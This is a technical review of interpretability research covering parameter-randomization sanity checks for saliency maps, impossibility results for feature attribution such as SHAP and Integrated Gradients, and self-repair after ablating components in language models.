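These arguments can justify some similarity between maps when part of the network is random, but not nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on a trained network, where the two scores differ. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that strong activations are the main cause of the insensitivity. They started the backward calculation in VGG-16 from only the strongest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the weakest 10% of its nonzero activations. In the upper layers, the two starting points gave almost the same map.

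### Noise gets the best marks

The measures of similarity have a flaw of their own. SSIM compares corresponding patches of two maps, A and B, using their averages μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Binder and colleagues proved that among maps whose covariance is not negative, the expected SSIM is closest to zero when the covariance is zero, and that it is then at most

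C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

With scores between 0 and 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If each map has a variance of 0.05, the bound is below 0.01.

Two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance. A program that ignored the network and output new random numbers each time would therefore get the best possible result on a test that rewards low similarity. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between normalized maps. The gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise, which may explain some of the gradient's success in the original test. The SSIM score alone is not enough to determine how much.

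Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps from a vision transformer before and after randomizing all its parameters, with 28 comparisons per method. "Overlap" is the share of the map's top-scoring tenth that stayed in the top tenth after randomization. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.10.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap |
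|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout (a variant) | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the output, appears completely insensitive by cosine similarity and completely sensitive by overlap. Cosine similarity is high whenever all the scores are positive and nearly equal. The maps (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00) rank their two pixels in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.99995. *qZACH-ViT* rightly warns against relying on cosine similarity alone. It wrongly describes Integrated Gradients as the most sensitive method by every measure used, since RISE and Grad-CAM both had lower overlap in its own results.

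### Where Guided Backpropagation does well

A conflict between two kinds of test led Binder and colleagues to these problems. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, one after another, with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which the randomization test had favoured.

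This shows that the Guided Backpropagation maps found regions that the network needed. But most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and blurring its most detailed parts will probably lower the score whatever method is used to find them. Zheng and colleagues explain the result similarly, arguing that the high-scoring pixels feed many active units, so removing them disrupts the decision. An edge detector might have done well too, but the comparison did not include one. The occlusion result is therefore compatible with a map that is nearly the same for every class.

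A different challenge comes from Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, who argue that the original experiment confused the effect of the method with that of the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, there is nothing to highlight except the digit. A trained and a random network may therefore give similar maps even if the method responds to both. They propose averaging the difference between the two maps over several tasks t in which the image x could occur:

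Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ a network trained on task t, and M′ a random network.

They then designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and the gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted the object that the network was trained to recognise. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With either method, a random network's maps covered both photographs, while those of the trained network, which was about 77% accurate, highlighted only the espresso.

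The evidence is mainly example pictures, but it is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to what a network has learned. It doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues, because the map does depend on the convolutional layers, and training on the new task could have taught those layers to filter out the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld would have had to randomize only the later layers, or compare the maps for different classes, to find out whether the map depends on the later layers too.

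### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) keeps the principle that explanations should respond to the weights but changes how the response is measured. *Smooth MPRT* (Model Parameter Randomisation Test) averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing the maps from the trained and randomized networks. It also randomizes the layers from the input upwards, so the early layers lose their trained features near the start of the test.

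Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look worse, because their maps before and after randomization became more alike. Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺-rule were barely affected. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The objection about noise is therefore correct, but about nine tenths of the gap remained. Unless the averaging left a lot of noise behind, most of the difference between the methods has another cause.

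*Efficient MPRT* makes no direct comparison between the two maps. It randomizes the whole network and calculates how much more complex the map becomes:

[ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e), with ξ = −Σ_b p_b log p_b

where e is the original map, ê the map from the randomized network, and p_b the share of pixels whose scores fall into range b. A faithful method should give a positive result, because a random network has nothing clear to explain. This avoids the reward for low covariance, but the formula ignores where the scores are. If randomization moved all the highlighting from a bird to the sky without changing the scores themselves, the result would be zero. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) used Efficient MPRT for remote-sensing images and judged randomization measures robust there, since they depend little on the kind of image. That is an advantage in practice,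 but it does not address the missing locations.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations that produce the maps. It represents each calculation as a probability distribution Π over routes from the output back to the input, and measures the distance between the trained and the randomized network as

H = √(1 − Σ √(Π_A Π_B))

summed over all routes. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no route in common. As soon as the first layer at the top was randomized, H rose sharply, and it levelled off near the value for two fully random networks. Yet some maps kept part of their structure. On a vision transformer, one form of LRP had a rank correlation of 0.454 with its original map after full randomization.

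So the calculations differ, but adding up the routes that end at each pixel hides much of the difference. The paper accepts that the map still fails the test, which matters because people look at the map. H can also be too sensitive. Reordering the units within a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function and the map unchanged, but it usually raises H because H compares routes unit by unit. A large H therefore does not show that the network's behaviour changed.

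### What a pass and a failure allow one to conclude

A pass shows that the map depends on at least some of the randomized weights, but not that it depends on them in the right way. A map made by a random number generator seeded with the network's weights would depend on every weight and explain nothing. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check for an effect, and advise against using it to rank methods that pass.

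Researchers still often treat a larger change as better. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes a complete change in the map as the desirable behaviour. In one test, shuffling the weights of a single layer left a correlation of 0.92 with the original map. This could be a fault in the method, or the network may have worked much as before without that layer's learned weights. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring how much the network's output changed.

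A failure counts against a method only if randomization substantially changed the network's behaviour and the comparison preserved the signs of the attributions where they are meaningful. Even then, it applies only to the layers that were randomized. The most useful follow-up is to compare the trained network's maps for two classes that should depend on different parts of the image. Objections about surviving activations or skip connections don't apply to this comparison, because the network stays the same. If the maps still match, they cannot explain why the network preferred one class to the other.

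Whether a map that ignores the later layers is useful depends on the task. Sixt and colleagues suggest that such a map may be good enough for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are predictive and the scan contains no conflicting evidence. It would be of little use for a photograph of a cat next to a dog, which contains evidence for both animals.

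## What does a score of zero say about a feature?

A score of zero usually raises less suspicion about an attribution method than a map that stays the same after someone scrambles the network, because zero seems to mean that the feature does not matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from medicine. In 2021, Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules for cancer trials. They took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, its measure of patients' survival.

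A feature can score zero and still affect the prediction, as in the investment model from the first section. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies the weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average. A customer who puts exactly the average $200 into the second investment therefore gets a score of zero for it, although every further dollar would add $10 to the prediction. The zero is still correct as a comparison with the average customer.

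### Seven claims behind one zero

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes between the things people might mean when they call a feature irrelevant. In the table, f is the model and the outcome is the real quantity it predicts.

| Claim | What must be true | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Global functional | Changing this feature alone never changes f, at any input | Queries over the whole input space |
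| Local functional | The same, for all inputs close to this one | Queries near the input |
| Pointwise functional | The derivative of f is zero at this input | Gradient |
| Marginal statistical | The feature alone carries no information about the outcome | Mutual information |
| Conditional statistical | The feature adds no information to the other features | Conditional independence tests |
| Risk-based | The best achievable accuracy is the same without the feature | Retraining without it |
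| Causal | Setting the feature to another value does not change the distribution of outcomes | Randomized experiment |

The functional claims are about the model, and the other four are about the data or the world. One claim can easily be true of a feature while another is false. For example, if the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it. Each coin is therefore irrelevant in the marginal sense and essential in the conditional one.

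Now suppose a table lists the same temperature in two columns and the model is f = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Either column adds nothing to the other, and a developer could drop one and retrain without losing accuracy. But the model uses both, and changing one of them by a degree moves the output by half a degree. (Redundant components inside a network raise the same difficulty for ablation.)

Whether dropping a feature lowers accuracy also depends on the kind of model. If the outcome is x₁² and the table includes both x₁ and a column x₂ = x₁², then x₂ adds no information beyond x₁. A linear model still needs x₂, because it cannot square x₁ itself.

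A feature can also add nothing to a model's predictions and still affect the outcome. If a drug's dose affects a patient only through the drug's level in the blood, adding the dose to a model that already includes the blood level won't improve its predictions, even though changing the dose would change the outcome.

A high score can also be correct for a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one sensor, x₁, measures the true signal plus some interference, and a second sensor, x₂, measures only the interference. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. The interference has no association with the signal, but the gradient for x₂ is −1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the gradient among the methods that give them non-zero scores. The article treats this as a problem, which it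 is for a scientist who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease. But the score describes the model correctly, since the model would be wrong without x₂.

The distinctions also matter in law and policy. Demographic parity, one definition of fairness, requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute. A lending model that ignores gender satisfies every functional claim in the table, and an attribution of zero to gender would be correct. Its predictions for men and women may still differ because it uses income.

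Some of the claims coincide under certain conditions. If an experimenter assigns the feature at random, the marginal and causal claims are equivalent. If the outcome is exactly f(x) and no feature is determined by the others, then f ignores any feature that adds no information, given some technical conditions. Raskutti and colleagues stress the need to check such conditions in each application.

Most attribution methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and the usual form of SHAP, give a feature zero if the model f ignores it, but a zero does not prove that f ignores the feature. Conditional SHAP can give a nonzero score even to a feature that f ignores. It fills in the missing features only with values that are plausible given the known ones, while the usual form fills them in without regard to the known ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two forms agree only when the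 features are independent. In the example of the duplicated temperature, suppose the model uses only the second column, f = x₂. Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to the first column, because knowing it reveals the second.

Raskutti and colleagues also compared methods on artificial data with 18 features. In one case, the formula for the outcome used six features, which formed three pairs of near-duplicates. Integrated Gradients, applied to the true formula, marked all six as important. Retraining without each feature in turn gave these six about the same scores as the twelve irrelevant features, because the other member of each pair could stand in for the missing one. Both results are reasonable, since Integrated Gradients measures how much the formula relies on a feature, while retraining measures how much worse predictions get without it. A benchmark that scored both methods against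 one list of important features would therefore unfairly penalize one of them.

### Saturation and cancellation

A score of zero can mislead even someone who asks only about the model. The two functions below each have a single input, x, which is set to 1, and the baseline is 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Gradient at 1 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−5x) | 0 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.993 |
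| 4x(1 − x) | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The curve 1 − e^(−5x) climbs steeply at first and then levels off, which is called *saturation*. Its slope is 5e^(−5x), about 0.034 at x = 1. Someone who read this gradient as the feature's contribution would conclude that the feature contributed almost nothing, although it is responsible for the whole output. The gradient correctly shows only that a small further change in x would hardly affect the output.

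Raskutti and colleagues saw the same thing in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They made attribution maps for ten images of a 0, five that the network classified with the highest confidence and five with the lowest. For the confident classifications, the maps from gradient and from gradient times input were nearly blank. Integrated Gradients still produced clear maps because it also samples the gradient between the baseline and the image, where the network is less confident.

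Part of such saturation can come from the last step of a classifier, which turns a raw score s into a probability p. With two classes,

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂s/∂xᵢ

When the predicted probability p is 0.999, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001, so every pixel's gradient shrinks about a thousandfold. Explaining the raw score instead of the probability avoids this problem, but saturation in earlier layers can still shrink the gradients.

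The other function, 4x(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0. Integrated Gradients gives

(1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ (4 − 8α) dα = 0

because the rise contributes +1 and the fall −1. Yet the slope at x = 1 is −4, so a small decrease in x would raise the output at once. The zero is the right answer to how much the output differs from the baseline output. It is a bad answer to whether the model responds to x.

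Like Integrated Gradients, any method gives zero here if it is complete (its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′)) and gives zero to features that don't affect the model's output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that when f depends on only one feature j, such a method must give j a score of f(xⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ).

Changing the baseline only moves the problem to other inputs. If SHAP compares the input with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average output is ⅔, and the score at x = 1 becomes −⅔. But the score is now zero at x ≈ 0.21 and x ≈ 0.79, where the slope is about +2.3 and −2.3, respectively.

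With several features, one feature's contributions can cancel across combinations of the others. A smooth version of the coin example is f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 when x₂ is 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two changes, +1 and −1, which is zero. By symmetry, x₂ also gets zero, and Integrated Gradients gives both features zero as well. But setting either feature alone back to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, so occlusion gives both a nonzero score.

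These functions prove that cancellation can happen, but not that it is common. Raskutti and colleagues, discussing a causal form of Shapley values, know of no work showing that cancellation is common in practice.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues show that cancellation is a general weakness of a large family of methods. The family has two defining properties. One is completeness, extended to an average over the baseline:

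Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here X is drawn from the baseline, which may be a single input or a whole dataset. The other property is *linearity*, which here means that when f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), feature j gets the same score as it would from fⱼ alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions, but the gradient is not complete.

The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the model behaves when feature j changes by up to δ in either direction. The user tests a null hypothesis, for example that the output stays constant, against an alternative, for example that it rises. Given the attribution scores φ, the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ), where h can be any rule, including a randomized one.

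*Specificity* is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, or 1 minus the type I error rate. *Sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, or 1 minus the type II error rate. The theorem uses the lowest value of each over all models that fit the corresponding hypothesis, since the user does not know which model is the real one.

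The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The baseline includes some values of feature j outside the range that the user is asking about, and the model accepts inputs there.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in the hypothesised way inside that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for any behaviour made of straight pieces.

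Then every complete and linear method, with every rule h, satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing reaches the bound, since its sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. A user who ignores the scores and flips a fair coin gets 50% for both, and one who always rejects the null hypothesis gets 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. So the scores cannot guarantee anything better than guessing.

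The proof constructs two different models that receive the same scores. In a one-feature example, the input is x = 1, the baseline is 0, and a user asks about the range from 0.9 to 1.1. Model A always outputs 1. Model B outputs 1 at x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 0.9, then climbs through 1 at x = 1 to 2 at x = 1.1. Both models output 1 at the input and at the baseline, so completeness requires a score of zero for both. Within the user's range, however, changing the feature has no effect on A's output but moves B's from 0 to 2.

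Let q be the probability that the user's rule rejects the null hypothesis when the score is zero. The rule keeps the null hypothesis for A with probability 1 − q, so specificity is at most 1 − q. It rejects the null hypothesis for B with probability q, so sensitivity is at most q. Adding these bounds shows that specificity plus sensitivity is at most 1, which proves the theorem.

The general proof does the same for any behaviour and any score. Tilting the straight piece outside the user's range can give the model whatever average over the baseline produces the desired score. Linearity extends the construction to many features. The other features contribute nothing in either model, so they all score zero and give no further information. The reverse argument shows that two models that behave identically near the input can receive completely different scores.

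### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not imply that SHAP users are wrong half the time. The models they use may be very different from Model B. For example, if users know that a model is linear, they can calculate a feature's weight exactly from its score, provided the feature's value differs from the baseline average.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages over a very simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. If n = 2 and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. The paper's general bound is 25%.

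The calculation behind this result assumes that the baseline has mean zero, but the published statement omits this condition. The condition matters because with a baseline fixed at 0.9, close to the input, the signs disagree for only about 1% of the models. The risk of disagreement therefore depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the input and how much the function bends between them.

What about the gradient, which uses no baseline? Bilodeau and colleagues argue that it always succeeds at detecting sensitivity to small enough changes, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are. The claim about the gradient needs one more qualification, because "small enough" depends on the function. Consider

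f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + sin(1000x)/1000 stays within 0.001 of the line y = x, but its slope, 1 + cos(1000x), is exactly zero at x = π/1000. A user who saw that zero would think x had no effect on the model's output, although changing x by 0.1 changes the output by about 0.1.

The gradient becomes reliable if the slope cannot change too quickly. Suppose that it changes by at most β per unit of x. The gradient can then separate models whose output moves by at most δε/2 within a distance δ from models whose output moves by more than δε, provided that

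δ ≤ ε / (2β)

For the wiggly line, β is 1000. With ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers only changes in x of up to 0.00005, which is too small to be of much use.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this observation into a general theory for tabular data. They start from a class F of models that the user considers possible. The prediction f(x₀) narrows F to the models that agree with it, F_predict, and the explanation narrows it further to F_explain. They call an explanation informative if, for a large enough random sample S of other inputs,

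Pr( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

To be informative, an explanation must sometimes rule out at least one pattern of predictions on other inputs. This requirement is very weak, yet common methods fail it when F is rich. The gradient is uninformative over all differentiable functions, and even over all continuously differentiable functions with bounded gradients. One can always bend the function in a tiny region around x₀ to produce any permitted gradient at x₀ without changing the function's value at any sampled input. The gradient becomes informative if F also limits how fast the gradient can change.

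SHAP is uninformative over decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores at x₀ depend only on the model's overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep tree can fit any finite sample with regions so small that they avoid those inputs. If the user knows that the tree has at most K levels, SHAP becomes informative, because such a tree has at most 2ᴷ different outputs and cannot fit every point separately in a sample larger than that. The proof relies on a sample of this size, which means over a million points for a tree of depth 20, so the guarantee may have little practical value.

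Günther and colleagues also prove that receiving many explanations does not help, as long as the number is finite. This is because their standard is certainty, so a model counts as possible until the evidence rules it out completely, however contrived the model is. They leave open whether many explanations could make some models improbable, which is closer to how people reason. They do not conclude that explanations are useless. An occasional wrong hint does little harm in debugging or exploring data. But someone contesting a refused loan needs a conclusion that holds, and to reach one they would have to know something about the model's complexity as well as the scores.

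### Querying the model directly

A user who can run the model has a simpler option, which is to change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can work where complete and linear methods fail. Suppose that the output cannot change by more than L per unit of the feature, and that at some point within a distance δ above the input, it differs from f(x) by at least ε. Because it cannot jump there, it must already differ from f(x) over a stretch of length at least ε/L. If the user tries n random values between x and x + δ, the probability of missing every difference is at most

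(1 − ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, eleven queries detect the change with more than 91% probability. If the model ignores the feature, no query will show a difference, so specificity is perfect. The impossibility result still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients under the same limit on L, because its proof also works with functions that obey such a limit.

The number of model evaluations needed grows exponentially when several features may have to change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 evaluations. An attribution may need at least as many. To estimate SHAP on tabular data, they sampled 500 feature combinations and averaged over 100 background examples, which suggests up to 50,000 evaluations for one explanation.

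### Experiments on eight datasets

The theorem does not show whether networks trained on ordinary data cause the same problem. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location in bacteria, and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST, and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples.

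They set two tasks. In the *recourse* task, the user must decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. In the *spurious feature* task, the user must decide whether the output is more sensitive to a feature than in 80% of comparable cases. To find the right answers, they moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in 20 steps and recorded the output. The simulated user relied on the signed score in the recourse task and on the score's size in the spurious feature task, with 40 different thresholds.

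SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but were also near chance in many cases. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The recourse result has a simpler explanation than strange curves like Model B. Even in a linear model where more income helps, SHAP gives income a negative score for anyone whose income is below average. The sign of the score therefore matches the effect of raising income only for people above the average. If people are spread evenly around the average, a user who goes by the sign will be right about half the time. The spurious feature task has a similar flaw, because a feature close to its average gets a small score however large its weight is.

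Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the baseline was each feature's average than when it was each feature's minimum, which supports this explanation. With the minimum as the baseline, the difference x − x′ is never negative, so it cannot reverse the sign.

Dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline would correct the sign for linear models. The theorem covers this correction, since it allows any rule for interpreting the scores, but the experiments did not test it. The experiments are good evidence against reading the scores at face value, which Bilodeau and colleagues note published applications have done. They are weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information.

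The image results are harder to interpret. Each feature was a single pixel, and Bilodeau and colleagues sampled only ten pixels for each comparison. Oddly, even the gradient failed to predict the effect of a small change to one pixel. When the researchers tried smaller changes, the output sometimes showed no change at the computer's numerical precision, so rounding may have affected some of the reference answers. The planted-feature tests, which use whole regions of an image, are a better guide to what saliency maps can do.

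### Changing the axioms

If completeness causes so much trouble, one might give it up. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. Besides settling the score of every one-feature function, the axioms leave little freedom for smooth functions of several features. Suppose that a method is complete and linear, and gives zero to ignored features. Its scores then equal

∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + a remainder

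where x₀ is any reference point and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. If the method also responds to changes in f at a limited rate, which they call Lₓ, the remainder is at most LₓdM/2, where d is the number of features and M measures how strongly f can curve. For a linear model, M is zero and all such methods agree.

They keep linearity and drop the other two axioms. Their construction starts from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, assigns scores to those, and builds other functions by adding boxes together. In their introductory example with two features, both between 0 and 1, the score of a feature is the average output when that feature is held at its current value and the other one varies:

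φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(x, x₂) dx

This choice makes zeros harder to interpret. For f(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁(1 − x₁) at x₁ = 1, it gives φ₁ = 0 to the feature the model uses and φ₂ = ⅔ to the feature it ignores. The framework allows other starting scores, some of which lead back to existing methods. But the example shows why the axiom about ignored features was attractive, since without it there is not even a one-way guarantee that an ignored feature scores zero.

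### Features that score zero on every example

People usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a whole dataset and drop the features with the smallest averages, so they seldom discard a feature because of one zero. Taking absolute values stops the positive and negative scores of different examples from cancelling, but positive and negative terms can still cancel within the calculation of a single score.

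Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, found that a feature can score zero on every possible data point even though the model depends on it. A small example shows how. Suppose that the data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and the model is

f = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The SHAP score of x₁ is exactly zero at both inputs, yet changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ = 0 and lowers it from 2 to 1 when x₂ = 1. SHAP mixes feature values from different examples, so it evaluates the model at (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. The outputs at those two points happen to cancel the effect of x₁ in the score.

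In this small example, one could still discard x₁ for real data, since x₂ always has the same value. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a stronger case with data on a ring, where x₁ scores zero everywhere but the output cannot be computed from x₂ alone. They found the function with an optimization program, so the case proves that this can happen but does not show how often trained models behave this way.

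Their remedy is simply to shuffle each column of the table independently before computing SHAP. The shuffled data then include every combination of values that SHAP evaluates. In the small example, the four combinations become equally likely, and x₁ scores +¼ or −¼ at each of them. They prove that if a feature scores zero at every combination of values that the individual features can take, the model does not depend on that feature at any of those combinations, so the feature can be removed.

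This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns the scores at one input. For a function such as 4x(1 − x), the score can be zero at a few points but not everywhere.

For scores that are small but not zero, the guarantee is weaker. If the output lies between 0 and 1 and the average absolute score on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function without the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below

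d² · ε

With ten features and an average score of 0.001, the bound is 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The bound also applies to the error on the shuffled data, not on the original data, where the error could be larger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the result to KernelSHAP, the most common way of approximating SHAP, with an additional term for sampling error. They do not recommend either method as the first choice for selecting features, since better ones exist.

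Even if the current model certainly ignores a feature, a retrained model may use it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to a single model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it never leaves such features tied. With the lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to exactly zero, one correlated feature can get all the weight and the other none. The paper's proposed method, DASH, combines the scores of several trained models and reports correlated features as tied. The zero is more useful for auditing one particular model, because it describes that model correctly, while the tie is more useful to a scientist deciding which measurements are worth collecting.

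## If removing a component changes nothing, is the component unimportant?

Removing a component and measuring the change in output can also give a misleading zero, even though it seems more direct than calculating a score. Suppose a network outputs 1 if component A or component B is active, and both are active. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both brings it to 0. This OR gate is the simplest case of overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour.

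The Shapley value gives A and B one half each, because a component adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second. That is more informative than two zeros, but the components of an AND gate also get one half each, even though removing either of them brings the output to 0. Removing the components both separately and together distinguishes the gates. Another option is to start with both components switched off. In the OR gate, switching on either one raises the output to 1, so activation patching finds both components when it restores activations and neither when it removes them. In the AND gate, it finds both when it removes activations and neither when it restores them.

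### Direct and total effects

A and B do not react to each other's removal, but in language models, later components often react to the removal of earlier ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measures this using two definitions from causal analysis. Let Y be the output, z a component's normal activation and z′ its replacement.

Total effect = Y(z′, with everything later recomputed) − Y(z)

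Direct effect = Y(z′, with all other components held at their original values) − Y(z)

Ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect is also easy to calculate in a transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, and the model computes its logits from the final sum. Apart from a last step that rescales the sum, a layer's direct contribution to a logit comes from its own term in that sum.

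McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers of a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to be larger, since removing a layer takes away that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured every later layer's direct contribution before and after.

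In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Some late MLP layers, which process each token separately, also lowered the leading answer's logit by less than usual. At middle layers, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensation. An earlier study of GPT-2 had attributed a similar effect to dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But Chinchilla, the model used in these experiments, was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

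Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct answer's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved without the head.

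Some of this is a side effect of the rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by its size. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, the rescaling alone gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Removing a head usually makes the residual stream slightly smaller, so the final LayerNorm divides by a smaller scale, S′ instead of S, and the remaining contributions to the logit grow by a factor of S/S′. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21 although no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough. Researchers can prevent this rescaling by holding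 S fixed during the ablation.

Another part of the compensation came from a few neurons that normally work against the head and do so less once it is removed. In Llama 7B, the strongest compensating neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In a smaller model, no single neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons for more than 16% of the tokens examined, so there was no fixed set of repair neurons.

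Rushing and Nanda also considered a more speculative explanation, in which the current state is a draft answer and each layer corrects its remaining errors. If an early head failed to do its task, a later head would do it instead. They support this with their finding that some "backup" heads began doing the earlier heads' task when given the earlier heads' input. However, some basic heads do not seem to have replacements, and they concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

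### Counterweights

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating response exists before any ablation. Suppose a component adds 2 units to the output, and a later component, the counterweight, always subtracts three quarters of whatever the first one adds. The counterweight subtracts 1.5, leaving 0.5. If someone removes the first component, the counterweight subtracts nothing, so the output drops by only 0.5, a quarter of the first component's direct effect of 2.

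The later component's contribution has risen from −1.5 to 0, which looks like a rescue. A true backup, idle until the first component fails and then adding 1.5, would produce the same drop:

| Removed | Output with a counterweight | Output with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 2 |
| First component | 0 | 1.5 |
| Later component | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Removing only the later component distinguishes a counterweight from a backup. The output rises by 1.5 if the component is a counterweight and stays the same if it is a backup.

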